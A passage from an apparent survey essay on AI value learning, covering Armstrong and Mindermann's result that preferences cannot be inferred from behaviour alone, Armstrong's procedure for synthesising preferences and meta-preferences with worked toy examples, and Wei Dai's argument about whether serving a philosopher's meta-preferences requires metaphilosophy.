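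The AI needs to find out what the person disowns, even though the model does not need an outside theory of rationality. People disown things by saying so, wincing or trying to change. These are all behaviour, so the proof of the first theorem still applies. Whatever meta-preferences the AI attributes to someone, there is a planner that would turn them into the same behaviour. When the smoker says she wishes she didn't smoke at parties, she may mean it, or she may know that her friends like to hear it. If the AI asks whether she means it, she will probably say yes in either case. Asking about a higher level produces another statement to interpret, and when the levels run out, the AI has to take the last answer at face value, which is also an assumption about the planner.

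A person can also be wrong to disown a reaction. A philosopher might dismiss their horror at the repugnant conclusion as squeamishness because their colleagues do, and be annoyed to learn that this was the reason. On the 2016 model, the horror is a bias if the philosopher disowns it, but disowning it is also a bias if they would disown that too. The AI has to know which judgment to trust.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about preferences that an AI can change. Two cases can have the same structure and still call for opposite treatment. One person is pushed to practise the piano and comes to love it, while another is pushed to play slot machines and comes to love those. The paper concedes that describing both people as reluctant at first and keen later may be incomplete, and that someone should ask them what else matters.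 The AI would then have to interpret the answers.

### Two thinkers with the same record

The same difficulty affects philosophical method. Ruth accepts simple theories, and Omar accepts theories that most of his peers accept. Both have judged the same 20 theories, and every simple theory on the list happened to be popular among Omar's peers.

| | 12 simple, popular theories | 8 complicated, unpopular theories | A simple, unpopular theory |
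|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Accepts all | Rejects all | Would accept |
| Omar | Accepts all | Rejects all | Would reject |

An AI has this record of 20 verdicts but does not know whether Ruth or Omar gave them. Suppose that each is equally likely to have done so, and that each follows their own rule 90% of the time. The probability of the record is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, on either hypothesis, so the odds remain even. A thousand more verdicts on theories of the same two kinds would not change the odds. Now suppose the AI has to act on a question in population ethics where one theory is very simple but most specialists reject it. Ruth would want the AI to follow that theory and Omar would not, so both actions are possible given the record. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) asks more generally which actions an agent might take in changed conditions when its past behaviour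 fits several models of how it sees the world.

More evidence can establish which of the two rules the thinker follows. A one-step hypothetical about a simple but unpopular theory would distinguish them, and if the thinker accepted the theory, the odds would move to nine to one in favour of Ruth. But the AI needs to know which rule the thinker wants to follow. Of two people who always favour the simpler theory, one might value simplicity, while the other might value the agreement of careful people but have a lifelong weakness for elegant theories. The AI should accept the unpopular theory on behalf of the first person and reject it on behalf of the second, even though both would accept it themselves.

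Asking directly may not help either. Ruth says she wants her views to follow simplicity and not popularity. Omar may well say the same, because he agrees with most philosophers and most philosophers disapprove of following the crowd. Under the 2016 model, that answer makes his deference a bias, and the AI should treat him as it treats Ruth. But his answer could equally be a product of that deference, and then the AI would be discarding his method because of the habit it was trying to correct.

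If philosophers came to approve of deferring to peers, Omar would change his answer and Ruth would keep hers. An AI that could predict this could distinguish Omar from Ruth, but it would still need to decide whether Omar's readiness to change is a failing or the way he wants to be.

### Building in assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond behaviour and simplicity, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions* defines the term as anything that separates explanations which predict the same behaviour. Such an assumption helps to define the person's reward, so observation cannot show whether it is correct. Designers can only ask whether the resulting definition seems good.

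The post tries out the assumption that expressed regret reveals real preferences. If someone says they are happy when given a sword but unhappy when given an iPhone, then on this assumption they prefer the sword. But they might be anti-rational, in that they wanted to lie about their preference and botched the lie. If they also try to get the sword, and behave consistently over many variations of the experiment, their being rational starts to become the simpler explanation. But expressed regret depends on context, since people are polite about presents from a beloved but formal relative. A rule that lists all the contexts is no longer simple. The AI could ask people which of their regrets are genuine, but it would have to assume that their answers are right.

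Designers also have to choose which kind of evidence to trust. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much this choice can matter, although it studied language models rather than people. The researchers fitted preferences to the models' answers and used those preferences to predict how the models would play economic games. In every game, every model earned more for itself than its answers implied.

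Gorman and Armstrong list other candidate assumptions, some of which are meta-preferences themselves, for example that moral values matter more than tastes. They think a full list would be far too complex to write by hand, partly because people are often unaware of what they assume. Programmers would have to try some assumptions, see what the AI does and refine them, and the AI would not be fully aligned until they finished. An AI for a reflective thinker might begin with assumptions that hardly anyone disputes, for example that a considered retraction in print outweighs an irritable remark, and use them to learn others. This would help, but to choose between the two readings of Omar, the AI would need a view on whether deferring to one's peers is a good way to do philosophy, which philosophers dispute.

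Designers can also try to adjust the person to fit the assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies to test whether designers can get people to express preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes. This could be useful when someone is rating a robot's movements. But a philosopher who learned to give verdicts in the form an AI expected might end up with a different method from the one the AI was meant to learn.

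### Looking inside the person

The theorem concerns behaviour, so an AI might get around it by looking at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a full house in a poker game against Bob. Only an unlikely pair of tens would beat her, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. Either she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that she probably will, or she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and has inferred from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show which one she has, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.

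Armstrong's later theory takes this route by treating the comparisons people make in their own mental models as their basic preferences. It would separate Ruth from Omar quite easily if an AI could see that Ruth considers how many principles a theory needs while Omar remembers who believes it. But Alice's code is informative only if its labels mean what they appear to mean, and brains have no labels. Philosophers also spend much of their time thinking through positions they reject, so an AI would have to distinguish a comparison Ruth makes on her own behalf from one she makes while imagining what an opponent would say. And if it saw Omar remember what his peers believe, it still would not know whether he was using their opinions as evidence of the truth or trying to fit in.

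### Relying on language models

Language models may already have learned the assumptions that programmers cannot write down. Much of their training text is people explaining one another's behaviour, in novels, advice columns, biographies and court judgments. A model that read about the party smoker would probably infer that she wants to stop and is weak-willed, without anyone telling it to prefer that explanation. The theorem does not rule this out, because the model has learned from people's interpretations as well as their behaviour. Designers who let an AI act on those interpretations still make a normative assumption, but they do not have to write out thousands of smaller ones.

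This probably works best where people agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite several studies in which people disagreed. American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagreed about the rational response to the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate a standard axiom of decision theory. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Interpretations of philosophical method are likely to vary at least as much. Some readers would call Omar modest and others timid, and a language model is trained on text by both kinds of reader.

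It would also be hard to tell whether the model had chosen correctly. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) argues that researchers should test a model on new decisions by comparing its recommendations with the best choices according to the person's true preferences. Researchers can do that when they have specified the preferences themselves, but nobody has such a specification for Omar. Further training on his writing would mainly help the model predict his next verdict.

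## Combining preferences and meta-preferences into one objective

An AI with a correct list of everything a person wants still could not act on it, because the entries conflict. A philosopher may love simple theories, hate where they lead, and think that such reactions deserve little weight. The AI has to combine these preferences into one objective. Armstrong's fullest account of how it might do this is his Research Agenda v0.9, published in June 2019, three months after the post that drew Dai's reply. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, presents the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring and people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis.

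### From separate comparisons to a common scale

The inputs are partial preferences, which are comparisons that vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, such as "I wish I was rich rather than poor". Each is weighted by how strongly the person holds it, and only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Armstrong separates preferences about the world, preferences about one's own identity, meta-preferences, and synthesis meta-preferences, which are about how the AI should combine preferences.

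Partial preferences are too narrow to guide an AI in unfamiliar situations, so the AI first groups similar ones and generalises each group. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of violence and theft wherever they occur. Armstrong thought that standard machine learning could already do most of this, for example by clustering, and that meta-preferences could help define the groups. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what bias is, and the AI can use that idea to sort their other preferences. Dai doubted that machine learning could generalise a concept such as conscious experience.

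Armstrong would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because ideas that normally go together may not do so there. He acknowledges that this penalty is the designers' assumption and that the person may feel completely certain about such preferences. The assumption is awkward for moral philosophers, who construct extreme cases precisely to separate those ideas.

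Someone also has to find the weights. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* has the AI find a general formula for how a person trades one preference off against another, smoothing out noise and respecting any limits set by their meta-preferences. But a commenter on one of Armstrong's later posts pointed out that people struggle, without noticing, to use a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the deeper problem that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them exists, even though a single utility function has to contain one.

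### How the weights combine

Armstrong first planned to turn each partial preference into a small utility function and add them all up. *Toy model piece #5* explains why he gave this up. Suppose someone prefers Athens to Berlin and Cardiff, and Berlin to Cardiff, Dublin and Essen, all with a weight of 1. If each preference adds half a point to the winner and takes half a point from the loser, Athens and Berlin both score 1, although the person prefers Athens in the only direct comparison between them. If they also prefer Berlin to a sixth city, Berlin scores higher than Athens.

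His replacement treats each weight as a request for a gap. A preference for H over G with weight *w* asks for the utility of H to be *w* higher than the utility of G. When the requests conflict, the AI chooses the utility function U that minimises the total of

*w*(ΔU − *w*)²

over all the partial preferences, where ΔU is the gap that U actually puts between the two outcomes. In the example, the direct comparison asks for a gap of 1 between Athens and Cardiff, while the route through Berlin asks for 2. The best fit is 4/3, with Berlin halfway between them.

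*Toy model piece #5* explains that the weight appears twice in the formula because Armstrong takes it to measure both how much better one outcome is and how much the person cares about getting the order right. He thinks these generally coincide in humans but could differ in other agents. They can also differ in humans. For example, a philosopher may be quite sure that one extra mild headache makes the world slightly worse and reject any theory that denies it, but the formula treats that preference as unimportant because the difference is small.

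The formula also cannot compare outcomes that no chain of preferences connects. If a person had compared Athens with Cardiff and Berlin with Dublin, and made no other comparisons, their preferences would not show how the two pairs relate. Armstrong gives every connected group the same average utility, and when a commenter asked why, he replied that there was no information to tell the groups apart. This could matter a good deal for a philosopher whose judgments about population size have no link to their judgments about keeping promises. The formula would weigh one against the other using a convention that the philosopher had never considered.

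### The sorting robot

In October 2019, Armstrong worked through the whole procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts blue eggs (bleggs) and red cubes (rubes) from a conveyor belt. Its preferences are muddled, as one might expect from sloppy training. For rubes, it prefers the rube bin to the blegg bin with weight 20, the rube bin to the floor with weight 12, and the floor to the blegg bin with weight 12. Its preferences about bleggs are the mirror image but weaker, with weights of 17, 9 and 9.

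Let a rube on the floor be worth 0, a rube in the right bin *x*, and a rube in the wrong bin −*x*. The comparison between bins asks for 2*x* to equal 20, so on its own it would make *x* equal to 10. Each comparison with the floor asks for *x* to equal 12. The AI therefore minimises

20(2*x* − 20)² + 12(*x* − 12)² + 12(*x* − 12)²

and gets *x* = 544/52, or about 10.46. The same calculation for bleggs gives about 8.60. These two numbers are the robot's objective so far, apart from some preferences about the belt.

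The robot mildly prefers a rube on the floor to a rube on the belt (weight 2) and dislikes any object moving a step along the belt towards the exit (weight 1). It has no preference that compares bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, so the equal-average convention applies. This gives a blegg at the start of the belt a positive value, although the robot never showed any liking for bleggs there. Armstrong calls these values very odd.

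The robot also has two meta-preferences. One, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It lowers the weight of every other preference by 2, which reduces both belt preferences to zero and removes the odd values. A weight of 2 is enough to remove these values, which ranged from 2 down to −4.44, because the meta-preference acts on the weights of the belt preferences, not on the utilities they produce.

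The second meta-preference, with weight 1, is that the robot's preferences about rubes and bleggs should be symmetrical. It moves the rube and blegg weights each by 1 towards their midpoint, so 20 and 17 become 19 and 18. The table shows the effect on the robot's objective, and what would happen if the robot held this meta-preference more strongly.

| | Rube weights | Blegg weights | Value of a rube in the right bin | Value of a blegg in the right bin |
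|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meta-preferences | 20, 12, 12 | 17, 9, 9 | 10.46 | 8.60 |
| Symmetry, weight 1 | 19, 11, 11 | 18, 10, 10 | 9.84 | 9.22 |
| Symmetry, weight 1.5 or more | 18.5, 10.5, 10.5 | 18.5, 10.5, 10.5 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

With a weight of 1, the robot's wish for symmetry closes two-thirds of the gap between the two values. In Armstrong's 2016 model, the wish would have prevailed simply because it was higher-order, but here a higher-order preference prevails only if it has enough weight. For example, Armstrong says that a vague desire to live by some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. A person can also give a whole class of preferences more weight without listing its members. *Moral as a preference label* describes a meta-preference for giving extra weight to whatever counts as moral, which the AI has to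 apply even though people disagree about what counts.

The example leaves out one of the harder steps, deciding which preferences to ignore. The robot slightly prefers some floor tiles to others, with a weight of 0.001, and Armstrong stipulates that machine learning will recognise these differences as unimportant. He says this part of the example would benefit most from a real machine-learning system. Such a system could plausibly learn to ignore floor tiles, but it is an ethical question whether to dismiss as noise a philosopher's view that killing someone face to face is worse than killing them from a distance.

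### Preferences about identity

People also want to be or do certain things themselves. For example, Armstrong wants to understand how black holes work, which is separate from wanting somebody to understand them. He suspects that such preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world and could be lost if they were simply added to the others.

Armstrong gives the robot a colleague to show how preferences and meta-preferences might combine. Asked in advance, the robot cares equally about what each of them sorts. During the work, it cares only about its own total until it has caught up. A function captures this by taking the smaller of twice the robot's own total and the sum of both totals. If the robot has 4 points and its colleague has 10, the two quantities are 8 and 14, so only the robot's own progress raises the smaller one. If the robot has 12 and its colleague still has 10,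 they are 24 and 22, and work by either robot counts equally. Armstrong uses a smoothed version so that the robot's priorities shift gradually.

The robot's two answers conflict, so the AI needs a rule for choosing between them. If the robot has a strong meta-preference for following the preferences it will later have, but wrongly predicts that it will care equally about both totals, the AI can correct the prediction and use the later preferences. A reflective thinker may well want something similar. But they may also want to work out their values themselves, and then an AI that handed them the right answer would satisfy one preference and frustrate another.

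### Preferences about the procedure

So far the robot's meta-preferences have changed only the weights, but a synthesis meta-preference changes how the AI uses them. Each of the robot's weights is an average of its answers to differently phrased questions, and some answers vary more than others. Suppose the robot thinks the AI should trust variable answers less, by subtracting each weight's standard deviation from the weight before combining anything.

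After the adjustment for symmetry, the weights are 19, 11 and 11 for rubes and 18, 10 and 10 for bleggs. Subtracting the standard deviations, which are 1 for the comparison between bins and 2 for each comparison with the floor, leaves 18, 9 and 9 for rubes and 17, 8 and 8 for bleggs. These weights give Armstrong's values of 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs.

The AI takes a weighted average of these values and the values from the standard procedure. The first set gets the weight of the synthesis meta-preference, and the second gets a default weight. If the two weights are equal, the results are about 9.42 for rubes and 8.81 for bleggs. If the synthesis meta-preference has three times the default weight, they are about 9.21 and 8.61. The robot's own preferences don't determine the default weight, so the designers have to choose it. If they chose a large enough one, the robot's views about the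 procedure would have almost no effect.

Armstrong accepts synthesis meta-preferences only if they concern how the AI combines preferences. He would accept "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "the final objective should be simple", which many philosophers want. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong's earlier post sketching the procedure, describes people drawn to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most well-being overall. Some of them would strongly prefer a wholly utilitarian objective to one that is 99.99% utilitarian and 0.01% something else.

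Armstrong's procedure would tend to give them the mixture. *Synthesising divergent preferences*, which applies an early version of it to population ethics, says he is very reluctant to discard any preference and would rather keep it in a much weaker form. A weak preference rarely affects a decision, and he thinks most AI catastrophes involve objectives that are too simple. This is a sensible precaution for an AI designer, but a philosopher who has concluded that one of their reactions rests on a confusion wants it removed, and would see the remaining 0.01% as a mistake the AI had preserved.

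### Ordering the levels

The AI has to know a meta-preference's final weight before using it to adjust other preferences. Armstrong therefore requires an order in which each meta-preference refers only to preferences below it. The AI settles the highest level, uses the result to adjust the next, and continues down to the object level. It does the same with synthesis meta-preferences, and combines the highest of them by the standard method, even if they are preferences against using that method, because it has to start with some method.

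If two meta-preferences refer to each other, there is no top level to start from. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggests trying every order and averaging the results. Suppose a person gives weight 6 to the view that principles should override reactions and weight 4 to the view that reactions should override principles, and that each reduces the other by its own current weight. If the AI starts with the principles, they keep their weight of 6 and the reactions fall to 0. If it starts with the reactions, they keep their weight of 4 and the principles fall to 2. The averages are 4 for principles and 2 for reactions. This method always produces an answer, though the person might not recognise either order as how they have ever thought. Armstrong presents it as an adequate method and says there is no real insight in the mathematics.

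A preference can also apply to itself. "I want a simple moral system" is simple, so it might increase its own weight. Suppose its base weight is 2, and each recalculation adds half its current weight to the base weight of every simple preference, including itself. Its weight then settles at 4. If each recalculation adds its full weight instead, its weight grows forever. "Simple preferences should lose weight" is also simple. If its base weight is 2 and each recalculation subtracts its current weight from the base weight of every simple preference, its own weight alternates between 2 and 0. A weight of 1 would be stable, but repeating the calculation from 2 never reaches it.

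In the earlier post, Armstrong avoided the most direct loops by not letting any preference count for or against itself. In the agenda, he lists self-referring preferences as an unsolved problem. He expects that logicians' tools can handle formal paradoxes, and worries more about people's habit of rejecting values because someone else has computed them. But a reflective thinker's central wish, to follow the best argument, also refers to itself, because it presumably covers arguments about how far to trust arguments. If a good argument showed that people should sometimes hold on to a strong reaction they cannot defend, following it would mean trusting arguments less. Barring the wish from applying to itself would make it easier to process but would somewhat change what the person wanted.

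### A philosopher who wants to follow the best argument

Suppose Ines is a philosopher with two conflicting preferences about population ethics. She recoils from the repugnant conclusion, so she prefers the small population to the vast one, and this preference has a weight of 15. The argument for the conclusion gives her the opposite preference, with a weight of 8. But her strongest preference, with a weight of 30, is a meta-preference to prefer whatever the best argument supports.

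The AI can collect these preferences, and we'll assume it can also generalise them. It can combine the first two by minimising 15(*x* − 15)² + 8(*x* + 8)², where *x* is how much better the small population is. This gives *x* = 7, so before the AI considers her meta-preference, its objective favours the small population by 7.

The next step is to let Ines's meta-preference change the weights, but the AI does not know which weights to change. The robot's meta-preferences identified them, because the AI could check whether a comparison involved a bin. Ines's meta-preference identifies them only once someone knows which argument is best. If it is the argument for the repugnant conclusion, her reaction loses its weight and the result is −8, in favour of the vast population. If the best argument shows that one of the steps to that conclusion is false, the steps lose their weight and the result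 is 15, in favour of the small population. Her meta-preference already has enough weight to produce either result. Giving it more would not help, because the AI still would not know which argument is best.

To choose between the populations, the AI would need only a probability that the argument for the repugnant conclusion was best. If it put that probability at 50%, the average of the two results would be 3.5, which still favours the small population. Above about 65%, the average would favour the vast one. But to get the probability, the AI would have to assess the arguments by the standards Ines would use, which is the task it was trying to avoid.

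The AI might instead try to generalise her concept of a good argument, as it generalises her other concepts. The robot shows how this could go wrong. When purple cubes and purple eggs appear, the AI could ignore them, treat them as partly rube or partly blegg, or put them in two spare bins between the others. Armstrong says the choice depends on how machine learning extends concepts, on defaults that the designers set, or on the robot's meta-preferences. If a purple shape with 20 faces then arrives, its colour doesn't indicate which category it belongs to. The robot might classify it as a rube because it has sharp edges, while another robot might classify it as a blegg because it is nearly round.

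The arguments Ines considers good are usually valid, start from plausible premises, survive objections and persuade careful people. In ordinary cases an argument that has one of these features tends to have the others, so the AI could judge by any of them and get the right answer. Population ethics is hard largely because its arguments can have some of these features without the others. An AI that relied on whichever feature was most prominent in her past judgments would be making a philosophical choice on her behalf, much as the robot does with the edges.

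Armstrong does discuss reasoning about conflicts. *Toy model #6* explains that he had left rationality to the synthesis meta-preferences, as one of several ways people resolve contradictions, so that the AI would only need to observe that people often resolve them this way. The post then defines rationality using one-step hypotheticals about conflicts between lower-level preferences. That could work for the robot, or for someone with a ready answer. But Ines has a method, and she wants to use it to examine, among other things, her quick answer to a question about the repugnant conclusion.

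*Resolving human values, completely and adequately* proposes another way to supply the input, in which the AI would estimate how a person's weights would change in futures where they met philosophical thought experiments and developed their values without undue influence from the AI. Armstrong calls it vitally important to define these futures exactly, but he had not yet done so. In the agenda, he remarks that a wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing would in practice undo his limit on long arguments, though he suggests that such a wish might cancel out because many different theories can sound convincing.

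If the AI accepted that suggestion for Ines, it would be left with the 7 in favour of the small population, and you couldn't tell from that number that the AI had ignored the preference she cares about most. Armstrong's *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, posted in November 2019, lists what an AI would need in order to infer what people want, and ends by saying that someone still has to deal "somehow" with their meta-preferences.

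### Adequate but not ideal

Armstrong says the synthesis is not a reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases agree, or any other idealised version of their preferences. Philosophers would get a more idealised result than most people only because they have strong meta-preferences for idealisation. The AI would correct errors of fact. For example, if someone wants to date a particular person because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI would keep the wish for happiness and respect and steer them away from that person. But it would not correct bad values, so a bigot would get a bigoted objective.

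His standard is adequacy, as defined in his earlier *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. Under that definition, the person's current values determine what counts as a disaster, and a strongly held value or meta-value must strongly influence the result unless their other values strongly oppose it. He thinks people have tried to settle human values too elegantly. Some adopt a tidy theory that ignores most of what people care about, and others analyse a tiny part of the problem in great depth, as the literature on trolley cases does. He compares elegant and complete solutions to utopias, which he says tend to be no good for real people.

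There is a good case for this. An objective that includes all of someone's preferences also includes their preference that the AI not kill everyone, which will pull the result away from many bad extrapolations. Armstrong also expects a rough approximation to be good enough. For example, anyone can see that most people would hate it if an AI ended all meaningful human contact because people dislike pain and relationships can be painful, so a very intelligent AI should see it too.

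A commenter objected that if the synthesis is a separate procedure that runs first and gives the AI its objective, the AI's intelligence cannot show that the synthesis works. Armstrong answered that he was describing how well an AI could approximate the ideal synthesis once given its definition. His argument therefore depends on the definition being right, and he agreed that the definition needed more research. He also hopes that many of the arbitrary choices in the procedure will not matter. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers whether the AI should use a person's current preferences about a remote situation or the preferences they would have in it, and expects the synthesis to reach an acceptable outcome either way.

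This may be true of avoiding disaster, but the choices matter a great deal to Ines, whose objective changes sign depending on how the AI handles one meta-preference. If the AI drops that meta-preference, the result arguably fails Armstrong's own standard, because she holds it more strongly than anything else and nothing she values opposes it, yet it would have no influence. So an adequate synthesis for Ines would still need a way to judge arguments on her behalf. Armstrong might reply that giving philosophy too much influence is dangerous. He warns in the earlier post that giving it more weight makes the result more coherent but increases the risk of losing something people care about. That is a reason to limit the meta-preference, but the AI would still need a way to apply it.

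### Whether there are preferences to recover

In a comment on the agenda, Charlie Steiner argued that the utility function is in the AI's model of the person, not in the person. In his view, people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description of what the atoms do. Once the designers have chosen a way of describing people and a procedure for learning their values, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check its synthesis against. Steiner thought the challenge had always been to model people as they want to be modelled.

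Armstrong largely agreed, and said this was one reason he writes about synthesising preferences rather than learning them. He had a similar experience when he tried to rank the *Star Wars* films. He concluded that his ranking had not existed until he made it, and that it could have come out differently.

Steiner still disagreed with Armstrong about how to do the modelling. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* compares the agenda to early work on image recognition. Researchers spent years designing features by hand, then did much better with large models, far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. Steiner thought Armstrong's categories and levels might likewise turn out to be unnecessary detail. He also distrusted the scheme's use of people's advice on how to reason about their preferences, the part that matters most to a reflective thinker, because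 people often give advice that would be disastrous if an AI carried it out. He argued that the scheme needs this advice because the AI keeps asking for isolated judgments instead of building one model of the person that could make those judgments consistent.

Steiner did not think a larger model would solve this by itself. An AI that learns only to predict people will tend to describe them at a far lower level than the one at which they have values. For example, when someone says they want to stay healthy, an AI that tracked the state of their organs might at present make the same choices as one that understood what they meant by "healthy". But if machines could replace the organs, the two AIs could choose differently.

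A commenter replied that this was the ordinary problem of generalising from examples, and that an AI could find every reasonable generalisation of what a person has said, invent cases where those generalisations differ, and ask the person about them. Steiner answered that generalising can mean several things. A model might predict more answers of the kind it has already seen. It might extend a pattern to new cases, such as writing 33 in binary after learning the numbers up to 20. Or it might learn from flawed examples to do better than the people who supplied them. He did not trust people to settle the hard cases by answering questions, because they contradict themselves and have not thought for long enough. Ines needs the third kind of generalising, since she regards her present judgments as flawed examples of where her method leads.

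On Steiner's view, then, the AI's result of 7 for Ines can only be a better or worse model of her by her own standards. It can't be inaccurate in the sense of differing from a number in her head. She wants the AI to model her as someone who follows the best argument, so a model that leaves out her arguments is worse. To build a better one, the AI would have to represent how she tells good arguments from bad, including in cases she has not yet considered.

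## Does acting on a philosopher's meta-preferences require metaphilosophy?

Dai's argument depends on the premise that an AI must be able to tell good philosophy from bad as the person would. That could mean predicting the person's verdicts, copying the method that produces them, or judging reasoning by the standard the person means to defer to. These usually give the same answer when the person is a careful thinker and the question is familiar, but they give different answers when the person makes mistakes. Whether the AI then needs metaphilosophy depends on what the person wants it to do about those mistakes.

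### Predicting, copying and judging

A pupil who always forgets to carry believes that 27 + 35 is 52. Someone who had marked enough of his homework might predict that answer without knowing how he reached it, while someone who had worked out his method could also predict his answers to sums he has never tried, such as 64 for 48 + 26. But the pupil is trying to add, and he would want 74 if a teacher pointed out the mistake. An assistant doing his accounts should write 74, even though he has never got a sum that needs carrying right, and it can do so because it knows what addition is.

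Philosophers also have habits they would disown. For example, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers see cases affects their verdicts. An AI that accurately predicted or copied philosophers would reproduce this effect, which few philosophers would want. Leaving it out is easy enough, since almost everyone agrees that the order of the cases is no reason for a verdict. But people disagree about whether horror at the repugnant conclusion is a similar distortion or a sign that the argument has gone wrong. A philosopher who wants the right answer wants the AI to discount the horror only if it is a distortion.

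| What the thinker wants the AI to act on | What the AI has to do | What it has to know about good philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| The opinions they will in fact come to hold | Predict their verdicts | Nothing, though it must predict which arguments will persuade them |
| Wherever their own way of thinking leads, faults included | Copy their method | Nothing, if the copy is accurate |
| What they would conclude if they reasoned well by their own standard | Judge by that standard | Which of their habits they would count as faults |
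| The right answer, even if their own standard would miss it | Judge by the correct standard | What makes philosophical reasoning good |

Dai's claim fails for people in the top two rows, because the AI can satisfy them without judging whether their reasoning is good. Someone who thinks their values are theirs simply because they hold them can be content with accurate predictions. Someone who would rather make their own mistakes than have an AI correct them can be content with a copy of themselves. Armstrong's suggestion of simulating MacAskill until he is satisfied would provide such a copy.

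The claim holds for people who want the AI to correct their reasoning. To do so by their own standard, the AI has to know what they would count as a fault, and "learning metaphilosophy from William" is a fair description of learning that. But the AI doesn't have to be able to state the standard, just as native speakers can use the grammar of their language without being able to state it. It also doesn't have to know whether the standard is correct. Whether the standard is correct matters only to people in the bottom row, who would need the more general solution that Dai hoped for earlier in the thread.

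Ines wants to prefer whatever the best argument supports. She could belong in either of the last two rows, and she may never have asked herself which. Asking her might not tell us, because she would use her own standard to answer.

### What Dai thinks philosophy is

Dai worries about unsolved philosophical problems, so his reasons for wanting an account of philosophy go well beyond serving one person. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2019) gives seven overlapping descriptions of philosophy. The first is that people do philosophy when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. He connects this to a common failure of machine learning, in which a system trained on one kind of input often responds more or less at random to a very different kind. People can sometimes notice that a case is unfamiliar, feel confused, and reason about how to extend what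 they believe. One of his examples is whether moral concern should include insects and learning algorithms.

A commenter replied that an ordinary statistical reasoner can do something similar. After seeing a coin land heads a thousand times in a row, the reasoner is nearly certain that it always lands heads. A single tail makes the reasoner less certain and gives it a reason to explore. This explains how a reasoner notices an unfamiliar case, but not how it works out what to think about it.

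Dai also suspects that philosophy can in principle solve any problem but is painfully slow, so people do better to use it to find faster methods. Philosophy helped them work out how science should proceed, for example, so they no longer have to settle each scientific question philosophically. He would like them to find a faster method for philosophy itself in the same way. Another commenter thought this gave philosophers too much credit, since they are good at asking questions and separating out the parts that some science can handle, but terrible at finding answers. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* gives a related account, in which philosophical reasoning divides a subject into concepts that let specialists work without returning to the philosophy. An AI acting for Ines would need to do more than divide the question well, because no science has taken over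 the comparison between her two populations.

The remaining descriptions concern how long philosophy takes. Dai thinks perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every philosophical question. In mathematics, people can settle a dispute by checking the steps of a proof, but in philosophy an objection nobody has thought of may defeat a step that looks sound, and another may defeat that objection. He compares philosophy to a General Turing Machine, a theoretical computer described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, which can revise its earlier output. It solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and the final output is correct, but an observer never knows whether the present output is final.

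All this describes when people do philosophy and how it looks from outside. A programmer could not turn it into a program.

### Programming a method and learning one from examples

Computers can add because programmers understand addition and wrote down the steps. If they understood philosophy that well, they could program it too, and would need Ines's writings only to learn what varies from person to person. Dai would count metaphilosophy as solved once people understood what they are doing, or should be doing, in philosophy at least as well as they now understand mathematics and science. Without that understanding, developers can train a model on examples of philosophers at work and hope it learns the method. Dai has also mentioned a middle course, in which designers use a partial understanding of philosophy to guide the model's learning.

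He sees two obstacles to learning from examples. Part of what drives a philosopher's thinking is hidden, and developers who don't understand the method have no good way to know that a copy of it won't eventually reach different conclusions. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing in response to them in ways that affect later proposals and evaluations. A model might learn to evaluate ideas fairly well, and an AI could then search for the arguments that the model scores highest. But philosophers provide too few examples of proposing new ideas, and nobody can observe the internal changes.

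A good judge of arguments can still choose badly when it has too many to choose from. Suppose a model scores arguments as Ines would, except that it wildly overrates one in 10,000. If she seriously considers 200 arguments in her career, there is about a 2% chance that the model overrates at least one of them. An AI that searched a million arguments would find about 100 that the model overrates, and the highest-scoring argument would very probably be one of those.

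Leaving out the changes causes a different problem. Suppose Ines accepted a move in population ethics at 30. At 60, she may rightly be suspicious of it because she has since seen it fail elsewhere. A model of her judgment at 30 would keep accepting the move, no matter how many arguments the model evaluated.

Dai thinks evaluation and search alone might work out well, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of this without understanding philosophy better. Four years later, in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he wrote that he was unsure how strong his argument about machine learning was. That argument gives people a reason to doubt that they would know when a model had learned the method, but it leaves open whether a model could learn it. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI doing philosophy but agrees that the biggest part of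 the challenge is that philosophical answers generally can't be verified. The speakers in a Forethought interview asked whether people could even tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond one's own competence.

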